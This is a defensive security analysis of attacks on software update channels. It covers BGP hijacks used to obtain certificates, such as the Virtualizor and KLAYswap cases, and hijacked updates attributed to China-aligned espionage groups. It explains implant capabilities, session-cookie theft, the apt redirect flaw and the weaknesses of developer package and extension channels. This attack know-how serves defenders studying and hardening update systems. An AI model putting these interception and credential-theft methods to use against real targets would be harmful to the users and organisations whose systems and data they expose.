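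An earlier attack of this kind took place on 3 February 2022, when attackers stole about $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, without breaking into the exchange. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million*. KLAYswap's website loaded some of its code from Kakao, a Korean technology company. The attackers hijacked the route to Kakao's servers, obtained a certificate for Kakao's domain from an authority called ZeroSSL, and served altered code over HTTPS. Users' browsers ran the code, which sent their cryptocurrency to the attackers. The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* (2022) reported that the attackers had planned the theft months in advance.

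Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton University had demonstrated this kind of attack in 2017. According to Cloudflare, the researchers obtained certificates from five leading authorities for domains they didn't own. They knew of no earlier real attack that had bypassed HTTPS so completely.

### Why checking from several places didn't help

The Princeton group's main remedy was multi-perspective validation. The authority runs its test from several places on different networks and issues the certificate only if enough of the results agree. Let's Encrypt introduced this in February 2020, but ZeroSSL still hadn't when the KLAYswap attackers chose it. Industry rules made the method compulsory for all authorities in 2025, so an attacker can no longer pick one that tests from a single place.

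Multi-perspective validation works best when the false announcement covers an address block of the same size as the real one. Each network then chooses between two routes, often taking the shorter, so only part of the internet sends its traffic to the attacker. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes the method as a defence against these "equally-specific" attacks. If the false announcement covers a smaller block, every network that accepts the false route prefers it, so the internet isn't divided in this way.

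Let's Encrypt tests control of a domain from five places. Suppose it allows one of the five tests to fail, and each place's chance of reaching the attacker is independent and equal to the share of networks the false route has reached. If that share is 10%, the attacker passes about one attempt in 2,000. At 72%, roughly the share at the height of the Virtualizor hijack, the attacker passes about 57% of the time and can try again after a failure. The five places aren't a random sample of the internet, so the real odds may have been quite different.

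Madory wrote that the attacker controlled the whole quorum, the number of test results that had to agree. The certificate shows that enough tests reached the attacker, but not necessarily all. Birge-Lee and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that some hijacks could fool every location from which a certificate authority tests.

### Two waves in 33 hours

Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) contains unusually detailed measurements. Softaculous took them from a public service that records the routes chosen by 368 observation points, mostly at large networks and exchanges, and reconstructed those routes at ten-minute intervals.

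| Period (UTC) | Announcements of the small block | Snapshots with widespread diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57, to 29 August, 08:50 | False route, appearing and disappearing | 26 of 71 |
| 29 August, 08:50 to about 14:30 | Hetzner's own route | None |
| 29 August, about 14:30 to 19:55 | None | None |
| 29 August, 19:55, to 30 August, 05:50 | False route, much steadier | 53 of 59 |

"Widespread" here means that more than a third of the observation points sent traffic towards the attacker. In a typical snapshot during the waves, when the route was spreading normally, about 72% of them did. All 368 points had the false route at some time.

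The first wave ended after Softaculous complained repeatedly to Hetzner. Hetzner announced the same small block itself, so the false route no longer covered a smaller block than Hetzner's, and most networks switched to Hetzner's shorter route within minutes. Hetzner couldn't easily have used an even smaller block to override the false route, because most networks reject announcements for fewer than 256 addresses.

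Hetzner withdrew this route that afternoon, and the false one returned about five and a half hours later. Ipregistry called the withdrawal the decision "hardest to defend in hindsight" and thought the timing suggested that someone was watching the routes. Hetzner announced the small block again the next morning and left the announcement in place. Softaculous complained that Hetzner had never warned it of the hijack.

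### What the 28% average means

Averaged over the whole 33 hours, about 28% of the observation points sent traffic towards the attacker. Diversion was widespread in 79 of about 200 snapshots (40%), and in those snapshots 72% of the points sent traffic towards the attacker, which gives an overall average of roughly 28%.

If 100 servers on networks like those of the observation points had each checked for updates once, at a random moment in the 33 hours, about 28 would have contacted the attacker. A server that checked once had about a 26% chance of being diverted during the first wave, 64% during the second and almost none in the hours between. A server that checked every hour had many more opportunities to be diverted.

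These figures describe routes, not victims, so a network with a thousand Virtualizor servers counts the same as one with none. The observation points are not a random sample of networks, and Softaculous warned that its reconstruction could miss some diversion as the route appeared and disappeared. For a server to be infected, its update check also had to reach the attacker and the download had to finish before the route changed.

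Softaculous said the malicious package had reached "a handful of servers", but it had no record of the downloads because they came from the attacker's machine. According to Ipregistry, one hosting company, AlbaHost, reported infections on 5 of its 34 Virtualizor machines. That rate of about 15% is a poor guide to the overall rate, because machines at one company often share a network and may all follow the same route at the same time. But "a handful" looks like a minimum, since a single customer accounts for five.

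Even a few infections could affect many people, because each machine may run virtual servers for many customers. The package gave the attacker full administrator rights and added a login key so they could return. Customers who visited Softaculous's billing site during the hijack may also have reached the attacker's server, so the company told them to change their passwords.

### Stricter authorisations and filters

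Madory and engineers on a mailing list run by RIPE, a European community of network operators, agreed that Hetzner should have authorised only the block it announced. The small block would then have failed the route-origin check. *RTBH and RPKI* (Bensley, 2026) quotes a message from Antonis Chariton, who was "almost certain" that Let's Encrypt wouldn't have issued the certificate. Madory thought the false route would have spread much less, which would have let multi-perspective validation stop the attacker.

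This is probably right, though it depends on how many networks reject routes that fail the check. Zet.net seems not to have filtered its customer's announcements. Bensley found that Hetzner wasn't on the published lists of networks whose routes NexonHost and Zet.net said they carried. A filter based on those lists would have stopped the false route before it left Zet.net. Bensley also pointed out that nobody can force networks to check routes, and that some only give a failed route lower priority. That doesn't stop a false route for a smaller block of addresses, because routers compare block sizes before priority.

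By 2 September Hetzner had restricted its authorisation to the large block. Hetzner had ended both waves by announcing the small block itself, but that announcement would now fail the check until Hetzner published a new authorisation. Bertenbreiter (2026) had raised a similar problem on the RIPE list three weeks before the hijack. Operators sometimes announce very small blocks to discard unwanted traffic during an attack, and new authorisations spread too slowly to be practical in that situation. Strict authorisation still seems the better choice for Hetzner, because it makes such an emergency announcement less likely to be needed.

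Amazon had already tightened its authorisations to match exactly the address blocks it announces. Madory had criticised them as too loose in 2022, when attackers hijacked addresses belonging to Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted by Amazon.

### Checking the whole path

A newer system, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), addresses the forged origin. A network publishes a signed list of its transit providers, and other networks check each step of a route against these lists. If Hetzner had published a list, a network using ASPA would have rejected the route, whatever the size of the block, because NexonHost wasn't on the list.

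Few networks had published such lists. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (2026) put the share at about 0.5% in January 2026, and Ipregistry reported 2.89% in early September. Hetzner had not published one. A list also has no effect on a network that doesn't check it, and Ipregistry noted that even fewer networks checked lists than published them.

APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes another hijack that passed the route-origin check. In July 2025 someone used forged documents and a lookalike domain to impersonate a small Indonesian internet provider. After a multinational transit provider accepted them as a customer, they announced other people's addresses under forged origins in bursts of five to twenty minutes. Loose authorisations also helped these false routes spread. APNIC concluded that ASPA would have made the hijack much harder, but that the transit provider should also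 have called the real company's registered contacts.

### Watching for new routes and certificates

Monitoring could have shortened the Virtualizor attack. An alert about a new block inside Hetzner's address space might have looked routine because the attackers had forged the correct origin. But nearly every observation point that had the route reached the block through NexonHost, and Madory thought this should have attracted attention. Hetzner would be unlikely to send all the traffic for one of its blocks through a small hosting company in Romania.

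The certificate could have alerted Softaculous to the attack even if nobody had noticed the false route. Certificate logs are public, and companies can ask for an alert when a certificate for one of their domains appears. An alert about the new certificate for the update server could have reached Softaculous soon after 21:30 on 28 August, more than eleven hours before Hetzner's countermeasure.

Certificate monitoring also covers attacks on other parts of the system. In October 2026 Google disclosed that attackers had broken into the registries that run the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. The attackers changed DNS records and obtained genuine certificates for Google domains without hijacking any routes (Sakis, 2026, *Gefälschte Google-Zertifikate*). Testing from more places would probably not have stopped them, because every test would have found the same false records.

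Monitoring doesn't protect customers until someone acts on the alert. Google's Chrome browser blocked the known false certificates automatically, but users of other browsers had to wait for the certificate authorities to revoke them. A software updater may not receive Chrome's blocklist. The Virtualizor certificate has since been revoked, but Ipregistry observed that this doesn't help anyone who had already installed the package.

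SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026) reported that Softaculous was adding signatures to all its packages in response. Package signing would have stopped the malicious update despite the certificate.

### What an attacker inside one ISP could do

An attacker on an ISP's equipment can already redirect requests from the ISP's customers, so they don't need a BGP hijack. No false route appears on the wider internet, so route monitoring wouldn't detect the redirection.

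The certificate is harder to get. Let's Encrypt runs its tests from several places on other networks, and they would normally reach the real update server without crossing the victim's ISP. The attacker would fail the tests, and an updater that checks certificates would reject the hijacking node.

If the compromised ISP also connects the update server to the internet, tests from every location may have to pass through the attacker's equipment. The attacker could then answer them all and obtain a certificate without announcing a false route. This requires access near the software maker, but in most known espionage cases the compromised equipment appears to have been near the victims.

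An attacker who controls the routers that an ISP uses to exchange routes with other networks could also try a hijack like the one against Virtualizor. Control of a DNS server or an ordinary gateway wouldn't be enough. Neighbouring networks would have to accept the false route, and anyone monitoring routes could see the attempt.

The attacker could also use a short BGP hijack, perhaps from another network, just to obtain the certificate. The attacker could then use the certificate inside the ISP against a few chosen customers until it expired or the authority revoked it. The false route would be gone, but the certificate would remain in the public log. The published accounts of the China-aligned groups don't describe this kind of attack, and the groups don't need a certificate for updaters that use plain HTTP.

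## Who was infected and what the malware took

Most known victims of hijacked updates were in China or used Chinese software elsewhere. Security companies rarely name victims and often give only their country and industry.

| Group | Where and when | Known victims | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackTech | Taiwan, 2019 | Organisations using ASUS WebStorage | ESET |
| Evasive Panda | China and Nigeria, 2020–2021 | Mostly members of one international NGO in China; one victim in Nigeria | ESET |
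| Evasive Panda | Location not published, 2023 | Several organisations, at least one of them attacked through its internet provider | Volexity |
| Evasive Panda | Turkey, China and India, 2022–2024 | Not described; hijacked updates suspected but unconfirmed | Kaspersky |
| Blackwood | China, Japan and the UK, from 2020 | Individuals; a large Chinese manufacturing and trading company; the China office of a Japanese engineering company; a Chinese speaker on a British research university's network | ESET |
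| PlushDaemon | US, 2019; Taiwan, 2021 and 2024; China, 2021–2024; Hong Kong and New Zealand, 2023; Cambodia, 2025 | In China, a Beijing university and a Taiwanese electronics maker; in Cambodia, a car-industry company and a Japanese manufacturer's branch | ESET |
| TheWizards | Asia and the Middle East, 2022–2024 | Individuals and gambling companies, among others | ESET |
| LuoYu | China and Ecuador, 2025 | China offices of a Taiwanese defence-aviation company and a Greek government body; a US trade organisation's representatives in China; an Ecuadorian government body | ESET |
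| SlippyNunchucks | Sri Lanka, 2026 | Chinese speakers connected to fraud schemes | ESET |

Several of the organisations are foreign and have offices in China. LuoYu attacked the Taiwanese aviation company's offices constantly from May 2025. ESET noted that the company also does some semiconductor work, and that the US trade organisation had reportedly lobbied to ease American tariffs on several Asian countries. ESET inferred the attackers' motives from their choice of victims and the timing. It didn't report which documents the attackers took.

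The victims outside China often had a Chinese program on their computers. The Nigerian victim received MgBot through Mail Master, an email program from the Chinese company NetEase, according to ESET. Blackwood sent the British victim two modules for stealing data from Tencent QQ. The attackers may have been looking for people with ties to China, but they may also have been limited to people whose software they could hijack, which would produce much the same list of victims.

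Even the victims described in published reports are hard to count. In early November 2025 ESET wrote that PlushDaemon had targeted a Japanese company's offices and a branch of a large multinational in Cambodia. Two weeks later it listed a car-industry company and a Japanese manufacturer's branch in Cambodia. These are probably the same two victims, but someone combining the reports could count three or four. ESET also often writes that a group "targeted" an organisation, which may include attacks that ESET's software blocked.

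### What the numbers can show

Most of the table depends on ESET's telemetry, the data its security software sends back from customers' computers. ESET (2026) says its researchers also use their own investigations and sometimes data from outside sources, including other security companies.

ESET's telemetry can show when a computer downloaded malware and which program downloaded it, but only for computers running ESET's software. If ESET detects four infections and its software runs on 40% of the computers that the attackers infected, the true total is about 10. If it runs on 2% of them, the total is about 200. The actual percentage is unknown and probably varies a lot between countries.

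Some other security companies may see less of NSPX30 than ESET does. The malware can add itself to the lists of trusted files kept by several Chinese security products, and its installer tries to stop Windows Defender from submitting suspicious files for analysis.

Small numbers also fit careful targeting, as in the supply-chain compromise of BigNox. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* describes similar restraint by attackers who broke into Notepad++'s update infrastructure and diverted updates for only a few chosen users, although they could have reached many more. A low count of detections isn't enough to tell careful targeting from poor visibility, and a campaign may involve both.

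### ESET's count of ten groups

ESET (2025), an activity report released on 6 November that year, counted ten groups using the technique. Its discussion of the technique leaves four unnamed and names six: LuoYu, PlushDaemon, Evasive Panda, Blackwood, TheWizards and FontGoblin. ESET promised a separate article about FontGoblin.

ESET said it had found an "ever increasing number" of such groups over the previous two years. It also said it had been looking for new cases, so some of the increase may come from better searching. The total also depends on how ESET distinguishes one group from another, and it does not show how many victims there were.

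The summaries of ESET's two later reports don't update the count. In its report for October 2025 to March 2026, ESET (2026) found that "content injection" made up 13.3% of the methods China-aligned groups used to get into victims' systems, and supply-chain compromises made up 3.6%. Content injection is the MITRE category in which ESET puts PlushDaemon's hijacked updates. The percentages in the chart would fit a total of 83 cases, with 11 of content injection and 3 of supply-chain compromise.

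The 11 may not all have involved updates, because content injection includes other tampering with web traffic. In March 2025, for example, Google found a campaign against diplomats in Southeast Asia in which attackers redirected web traffic to deliver a signed downloader. Whitsell, who described the case for Google, wrote that the attackers also relied on deceiving the user.

Trends based on one company's data need similar caution. *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reported that the security company Trellix had seen 41.4% less China-linked activity between April and September. The drop may reflect new priorities in Beijing, or attackers may have moved to routers and other equipment where Trellix sees less.

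### What the implants collect

Evasive Panda's MgBot is a small backdoor that downloads modules for particular jobs. ESET listed nine:

- Three collect from Tencent's chat programs. One records keystrokes, but only while a QQ chat window is in front, another copies QQ's message history, and the third steals information from WeChat.
- Two steal saved passwords. They cover browsers such as Chrome and Firefox, the email programs Outlook and Foxmail, and FileZilla and WinSCP, which people use to move files to and from servers.
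- One steals cookies from Chrome, Firefox and Edge.
- One copies files from hard disks, USB drives and CDs if their names contain chosen keywords and their sizes fall within set limits.
- One records sound going into and out of the computer.
- One copies text from the clipboard and collects a record of the USB drives that the computer has used.

The malware's focus on Tencent's programs fits the group's Chinese-speaking victims, but its password, cookie and file modules would work just as well against software developers anywhere. Developers often copy passwords and access keys to the clipboard, and a password saved in WinSCP may give an attacker direct access to a company server.

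Blackwood's NSPX30 also mainly targets chat programs. Its backdoor has built-in modules that record keystrokes, take screenshots and list the installed software. The attackers could also use that list to find other updates to hijack. Other modules load when the implant is running inside a particular chat program. Of the three that ESET obtained, one copies passwords, chat logs and contact lists from QQ's databases, another intercepts QQ messages, and the third records audio conversations in several programs, including Skype. The code refers to at least three more modules that ESET didn't have, including ones for WeChat and Telegram. NSPX30 also gives its operators a command line on the infected computer, so they aren't limited to what the modules collect.

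PlushDaemon's SlowStepper is a toolkit with "dozens of components", according to ESET's *Chinese PlushDaemon group compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025). It takes data from browsers and from chat programs such as WeChat and Telegram, searches for documents and steals passwords. ESET reported that it can also take photos and record audio and video.

MACMA gives Evasive Panda similar access to Macs. Google's researchers reported in 2021 that it could record keystrokes and sound, capture the screen, transfer files and run commands.

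On some computers in Volexity's investigation, the attackers installed a Chrome extension after MACMA or MgBot. They presented it as a tool for loading pages in a mode compatible with Internet Explorer, but it copied the browser's cookies to a Google Drive account that the attackers controlled, Help Net Security reported. Many companies use Google Drive, so they can't easily block it, and an upload there doesn't look unusual.

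### How a stolen cookie opens company systems

A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in to a website. For example, when a researcher logs in to their employer's code-hosting service with a password and a code from their phone, the service checks both and sends the browser a cookie containing a long random value. The browser returns this value with every later request, so the researcher doesn't have to log in again for each page.

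If attackers copy that cookie into their own browser, the service may treat them as the researcher and not require the password or phone code, because the researcher has already passed both checks. The attackers can then read whatever the researcher can, without putting malware on the service or the company's servers. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it protects the cookie only as it crosses the network, and the malware takes it from the computer.

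One cookie can give attackers access to many systems if the company uses single sign-on, in which one login covers email, documents, code and cloud computing. Some services detect a cookie on an unfamiliar device and ask for a new login. Otherwise, the attackers can stay logged in until the session expires or someone ends it. Cleaning the infected laptop doesn't end the session, and at some services neither does changing the password.

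Evasive Panda's CloudScout tool uses cookies stolen by MgBot to copy data from victims' Google Drive, Gmail and Outlook accounts. The *Evasive Panda* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue, lists ESET's October 2024 report on the tool.

A stolen password is less useful if the service also requires a second factor. But some company servers accept a password alone, and people reuse passwords. An infected personal laptop can therefore expose an employer's data if its owner uses it for work accounts or keeps work passwords in its browser.

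### No known victim at an AI developer

No published report names an AI developer or any of its staff as a victim of hijacked updates. The Beijing university may well do AI research, but ESET didn't say which part of it PlushDaemon attacked.

China-aligned groups have attacked the AI field in other ways. In May 2026 ESET reported that one such group, which it calls NegativeGlimmer, had targeted an AI and robotics company in South Korea. ESET suggested that the attack reflected Beijing's long-standing interest in strategic technologies. It had also seen the group use an apparent party invitation to get malware onto a computer at a government organisation in Panama.

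*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes phishing emails that another group sent to AI experts in July 2026. The senders posed as a former White House official and a foreign-policy expert, and invited the recipients to join a nonexistent AI policy committee. Those who replied received links to a fake OneDrive login page. The recipients it describes worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, although the headline refers to AI firms. The attackers wanted access to cloud accounts, which MgBot's password and cookie modules can also provide.

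The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that AI developers are safe from hijacked updates. ESET's public reports contain a small fraction of what it tells paying customers, and they often appear years after an attack. A company that finds such an infection may also keep it quiet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that one of these groups has infected staff computers at an AI developer this way, and a 20% chance that such an infection would have become public. Hearing of no case should lower their estimate only to about 26%.

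A better reason to think the risk has been limited so far is that most of the hijacked programs are Chinese consumer products, which an AI developer in Europe or the United States may have on few work computers. The risk is probably higher for developers in China, for foreign developers' offices there, and for employees anywhere who type with Sogou or use QQ to talk to their families.

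## Update and package channels on AI developers' machines

A developer's computer downloads code from many places: the operating system's maker, package registries, extension marketplaces, driver makers and companies that sell AI assistants. Each channel has its own way of checking what arrives. Four questions help to judge how exposed a channel is:

1. Does it encrypt the transfer and check the server's certificate?
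2. Does the computer check a signature before installing anything?
3. Does the maker keep the signing key away from the download server?
4. Can the update run without anyone agreeing to it?

A channel is protected by signature if the computer rejects files without a valid signature, even over plain HTTP. If the computer checks only the connection, the channel depends on HTTPS alone. A channel is open to interception in some configurations if a version or setting that people use has neither protection. Where the signing key is kept and whether the user has to agree don't change these classifications, but they do affect how much damage someone could do by breaking into the server.

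AOMEI's backup program would have passed only the first test. The Hacker News reported that the checksum for each update was in the same unsigned file as the download link, and that background services ran the update without the user's approval.

### Operating systems and browsers

Someone intercepting network traffic can delay updates to Windows, macOS, Chrome and Firefox but can't replace them. Windows gets its update instructions from Microsoft over HTTPS and may download the large files over HTTP, but it installs them only if they match the expected hashes and have Microsoft's signature. Apple signs macOS updates, and Chrome and Firefox check signatures from Google and Mozilla.

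Attackers have beaten signature checks on updates at least once. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, a spying program, had spread across local networks as a fake Windows update. An infected computer posed as a proxy and answered other computers' update requests with files that had a forged Microsoft signature. The attackers had exploited a weakness in MD5, a hash function that Microsoft still used for some certificates. Microsoft then withdrew those certificates.

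Many companies distribute Windows updates from their own servers. In 2015 the researchers Paul Stone and Alex Chapman showed that if computers contacted such a server over HTTP, an attacker who intercepted the traffic could offer them a genuine Microsoft-signed administration tool as an update, with unsigned instructions for what the tool should run. Microsoft recommends HTTPS for these servers, but each company has to set it up.

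### How apt protects files sent over HTTP

Debian, Ubuntu and related Linux systems, which are common on the servers that AI developers use, install software with a program called apt. Many of them still download packages over plain HTTP. This is normally safe because apt checks each file against a signed index:

1. apt downloads a short release file and checks its signature with a public key that came with the operating system.
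2. The release file contains the hashes of the package lists. apt downloads a list and checks that its hash matches.
3. The list contains a hash for every package. apt downloads the package and checks that hash too.

If an attacker replaces a package, its hash no longer matches the list. If they also change the list, it no longer matches the release file, and if they change the release file, the signature fails. The volunteer-run servers that distribute Debian's packages don't have the signing key, so someone who breaks into one of them can't forge an update either. The release file for Debian's security updates also has an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can keep serving an old one.

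In January 2019 the researcher Max Justicz found a way around these protections (CVE-2019-3462). apt used a separate helper process for downloads, which sent the main program text messages that included the hashes of the fetched files. An attacker who intercepted a request could answer it with a redirect whose address contained a hidden line break followed by more text. The helper copied the address into its report, and the main program read the extra text as a separate message saying that the download had finished. The attacker could include the correct hashes in this false message because the hashes are public. apt, running with full administrator rights, then installed a different file that the attacker had slipped into an earlier download.

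Debian released a fix on 22 January. Because the fix also had to arrive through apt, Debian advised users to switch off redirects while installing it.

Some Debian developers had argued that apt didn't need HTTPS because the signatures already protected the packages. Justicz thought HTTPS should be the default, since it would have kept an ordinary interceptor from using the flaw. It wouldn't have stopped a malicious download server. The flaw supports using both HTTPS and signatures, because apt has to process a server's replies before it can check them, and a mistake in that code can make the signatures useless.

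Users can add repositories from other organisations, such as NVIDIA, by installing their keys. An administrator can also tell apt to accept an unsigned repository. If that repository uses HTTP, an interceptor can replace its packages.

### Python, JavaScript and containers

pip, the standard installer for Python packages, downloads them over HTTPS from a registry called PyPI. It compares each file with a hash, but the hash normally comes from PyPI too. Since 2024 PyPI has also accepted signed statements about where a package was built, but in 2025 pip didn't check them by default. conda, another installer popular with researchers, also relies on hashes from the download server. It can check signatures on some package lists, but only if the user switches this on.

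npm, which installs JavaScript packages, is slightly different. Its registry signs every package version, but an ordinary installation checks only the hash, and users have to run a separate command to check the signatures. All three installers therefore depend on HTTPS alone in normal use.

A project can reduce this dependence by recording the expected hashes of its packages in a lock file. The installer will then reject a different file that an interceptor supplies later. The lock file doesn't help with the first download or with a new version, because the developer has no earlier hash to compare.

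Container images bundle a program with the system files it needs. A developer usually requests an image by its name and a label such as "latest", and the registry selects the image to send. If the developer requests the image by its hash instead, the computer can detect any substitute. Signature checks are optional. Docker, the best-known container program, requires HTTPS by default, but an administrator can allow unencrypted connections to specific registries. Companies sometimes do this for a registry inside their own network, which leaves that traffic exposed to anyone who gets into the network.

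### Editor extensions and AI assistants

Microsoft's marketplace signs extensions for its VS Code editor, which checks the signature during installation and usually updates extensions automatically. The signature check means an interceptor can't alter an extension in transit. But because the signature comes from the marketplace, it doesn't prove that the author meant to publish the extension.

Cursor, an AI code editor based on VS Code, has its own extension marketplace. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace distributed a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for about eleven hours. Cursor's *Security notice* put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. The attackers had put the malicious copies directly on the cache that serves the marketplace, according to a Cursor statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks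 AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the break-in to an access key that Cursor had issued to another AI company, Fireworks, which had exposed it.

The altered extension tried to give the attackers remote access through SSH, a standard way of logging in to another computer. This failed on most Macs and Windows computers because it needed administrator rights. The extension still sent the attackers details of each computer, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that appeared to hold passwords or access keys.

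The malicious Claude Code extension came from Cursor's genuine service, so encryption didn't stop it. Editors installed it, so no signature check stopped it either. An editor set to update automatically could have installed the malicious version without any action by the user, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Cursor found no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected.

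Assistants that run outside an editor often update themselves too. Claude Code does so in the background if the user installed it with Anthropic's own installer. Anthropic signs the Mac and Windows programs, but unless an assistant's updater is confirmed to check the signature, it is safer to assume that the updater depends on HTTPS. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are also available through npm, and copies installed that way have npm's protections.

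Many developer tools, including Claude Code and the Mac package manager Homebrew, offer a one-line command that downloads an installation script and runs it immediately. Users rarely read the script. HTTPS is usually the only protection at this stage. The script may contain a hash for checking the program it downloads, but an attacker who can replace the script can replace the hash too.

### Notepad++: redirected at the hosting company

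For several months in 2025, attackers redirected updates for selected users of Notepad++, a free Windows text editor that many programmers use. They did not change the editor's code or, as far as anyone has reported, tamper with the victims' routers or internet providers.

The editor's updater, WinGUp, requests a manifest from the Notepad++ website, then downloads and runs the new installer linked in it. The website was on a shared server, which a hosting company used for several customers' sites. The attackers broke into this server and made it send certain visitors a manifest that linked to the attackers' server. *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach*, an analysis by the security company AISLE, points out that such an attacker could choose victims by their IP addresses and send everyone else the genuine manifest. HTTPS couldn't expose the change because the real server was sending the false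 manifest.

CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reprints the full account that the project's maintainer, Don Ho, published on 2 February 2026. The account includes a statement from the hosting company, which found that the attackers had searched specifically for the Notepad++ site and hadn't targeted any other customer on the server. According to Ho, the attack began in June 2025. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the company updated its system software during routine maintenance. But they still had passwords or keys for the company's internal services, which "could have allowed" them to keep redirecting traffic until 2 December.

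The attackers appear to have kept sending malicious updates after they lost the server. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports such updates in late July and early August, then none until the middle of September, two weeks after that loss, and more until the end of October. An outside expert who worked with Ho thought the attack had stopped on 10 November. The hosting company's later date is compatible with this because it marks the end of possible access rather than the last known infection.

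Kaspersky saw attempts against about a dozen computers. They belonged to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service company in Vietnam. Kaspersky's software blocked the attacks it detected. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three reported victims, which may overlap with Kaspersky's, and described them as organisations with interests in East Asia. Victims told him that attackers had been typing commands on their computers by hand, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

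The manifest linked to the malicious installers over plain HTTP, on servers identified only by IP address. WinGUp accepted these links and ran whatever it downloaded. Some installers first collected a list of running programs and other details about the computer. The attackers changed the rest of the malware about once a month. Several versions installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that attackers often misuse, and one installed a new backdoor that the American security company Rapid7 named Chrysalis.

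Chrysalis can run commands, copy files in both directions and delete itself. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) noted that the web address it contacts follows the same pattern as those used by the chat service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Rapid7 thought the attackers were trying to make the traffic look ordinary. This disguise might work especially well at a company whose staff use AI services all day.

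#### Who did it, and what the evidence shows

The evidence that a Chinese group carried out the attack is stronger than the evidence for any particular group. Rapid7 attributed it to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group active since 2009 that mainly targets Southeast Asia. Beaumont had named a different Chinese group, Violet Typhoon. Ho wrote only that several researchers thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was likely responsible.

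Beaumont also suggested in December 2025 that the attackers might be inside an internet provider. That was a reasonable guess, because few people visit the Notepad++ site and the victims' computers would have shown much the same traces either way. The hosting company's logs pointed to its own server instead. Without those logs, the case might have been recorded as another suspected interception at a provider.

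Rapid7's forensic evidence was more limited than its headline finding. On the computer it examined, Notepad++ ran, then WinGUp, and then the malicious file, but Rapid7 found nothing to confirm whether the attackers had used the updater or replaced a plugin. Kaspersky answered that question when it reported that WinGUp itself had launched the malicious installers.

Rapid7 wrote in a follow-up, *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the attackers hadn't exploited a flaw in the application. The project's notice of 9 December described a weakness in how the updater checked files. The two accounts differ mostly in wording. The attackers broke in at the hosting company, and the missing check in WinGUp let them use that access to infect users' machines. The official US record of the flaw, CVE-2025-15556, covers any attacker who could intercept or redirect the updates, wherever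 they were. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 12 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 March for a fix.

#### What Notepad++ changed

Version 8.8.8, released in mid-November 2025, accepted downloads only from GitHub, a code-hosting service. This blocked links to the attackers' servers, but a download's address doesn't prove who made it. Notepad++ (2025) announced that the updater in version 8.8.9, released on 9 December, checked the installer's signature and certificate and stopped the update if either was wrong.

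Notepad++ also replaced the certificate it used to sign its programs. It had previously made its own, and users could install a matching root certificate so that Windows would trust it. This was risky because anyone who steals a root certificate's key may be able to sign other things that the computer will trust. Since version 8.8.7 the project has used a certificate from GlobalSign, a recognised authority. In version 8.9 it stopped using its own certificate entirely and advised users to remove the old root certificate. Notepad++ also began logging failed update checks, which could help users notice an attack.

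The installer's signature didn't protect the manifest, so an attacker might still have offered an old, genuine version. The website now signs the manifest as well, and Don Ho announced on the project's forum that the updater checks this signature from version 8.9.2. The same release removed insecure options from the updater and restricted it to launching signed programs when managing plugins.

Ho moved the website to another hosting company and told users to download version 8.9.1 manually. Attackers who broke into the new server would still need a valid signature on an installer. The signed manifest would give less protection in that case if the server holds the key used to sign it, and the project has not announced where it keeps that key.

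### Drivers, firmware and Chinese programs

Windows normally loads a driver into the kernel only if it has a signature that Microsoft accepts, but the driver's installer and updater are ordinary programs and may do fewer checks. AMD's repaired updater, for example, uses HTTPS but seemed to check downloads only with a simple checksum. Linux users can get NVIDIA's graphics drivers more safely through a signed repository.

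Firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware, has had similar faults. In May 2023 the security company Eclypsium reported that the firmware on more than 250 models of Gigabyte motherboard placed a small program in Windows each time the computer started. This program downloaded and ran other software without checking a signature, in one case over plain HTTP. Gigabyte released corrected firmware soon after. Computers do check the signatures on firmware updates that arrive through Windows Update or through the service that most Linux systems use.

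Chinese typing, chat and office programs are the most vulnerable group. Reports of hijacked updates for Sogou, Tencent QQ and WPS Office show that these programs were vulnerable at the time, but not whether every current version is safe. An employer may keep such programs off its own laptops but has little control over a home computer that an employee also uses for work email.

### The verdicts

The last column gives the date of the documentation or incident report each verdict is based on, and an updater may have changed since then. "Unattended" means an update can install without the user agreeing each time.

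| Channel | Encrypted | Signature checked | Key kept apart | Unattended | Verdict | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Update, from Microsoft | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protected by signature | 2025 |
| Windows updates from a company server over HTTP | No | Files only | Yes | Yes | Open to interception in some configurations | 2025 |
| macOS, Chrome, Firefox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protected by signature | 2025 |
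| apt, official repositories | Often not | Yes | Yes | Optional | Protected by signature | 2025 |
| apt, unsigned repository over HTTP | No | No | No key | Optional | Open to interception in some configurations | 2025 |
| pip and conda | Yes | Not by default | Not relevant by default | No | Dependent on HTTPS alone | 2025 |
| npm | Yes | Separate command | Registry holds it | No | Dependent on HTTPS alone | 2025 |
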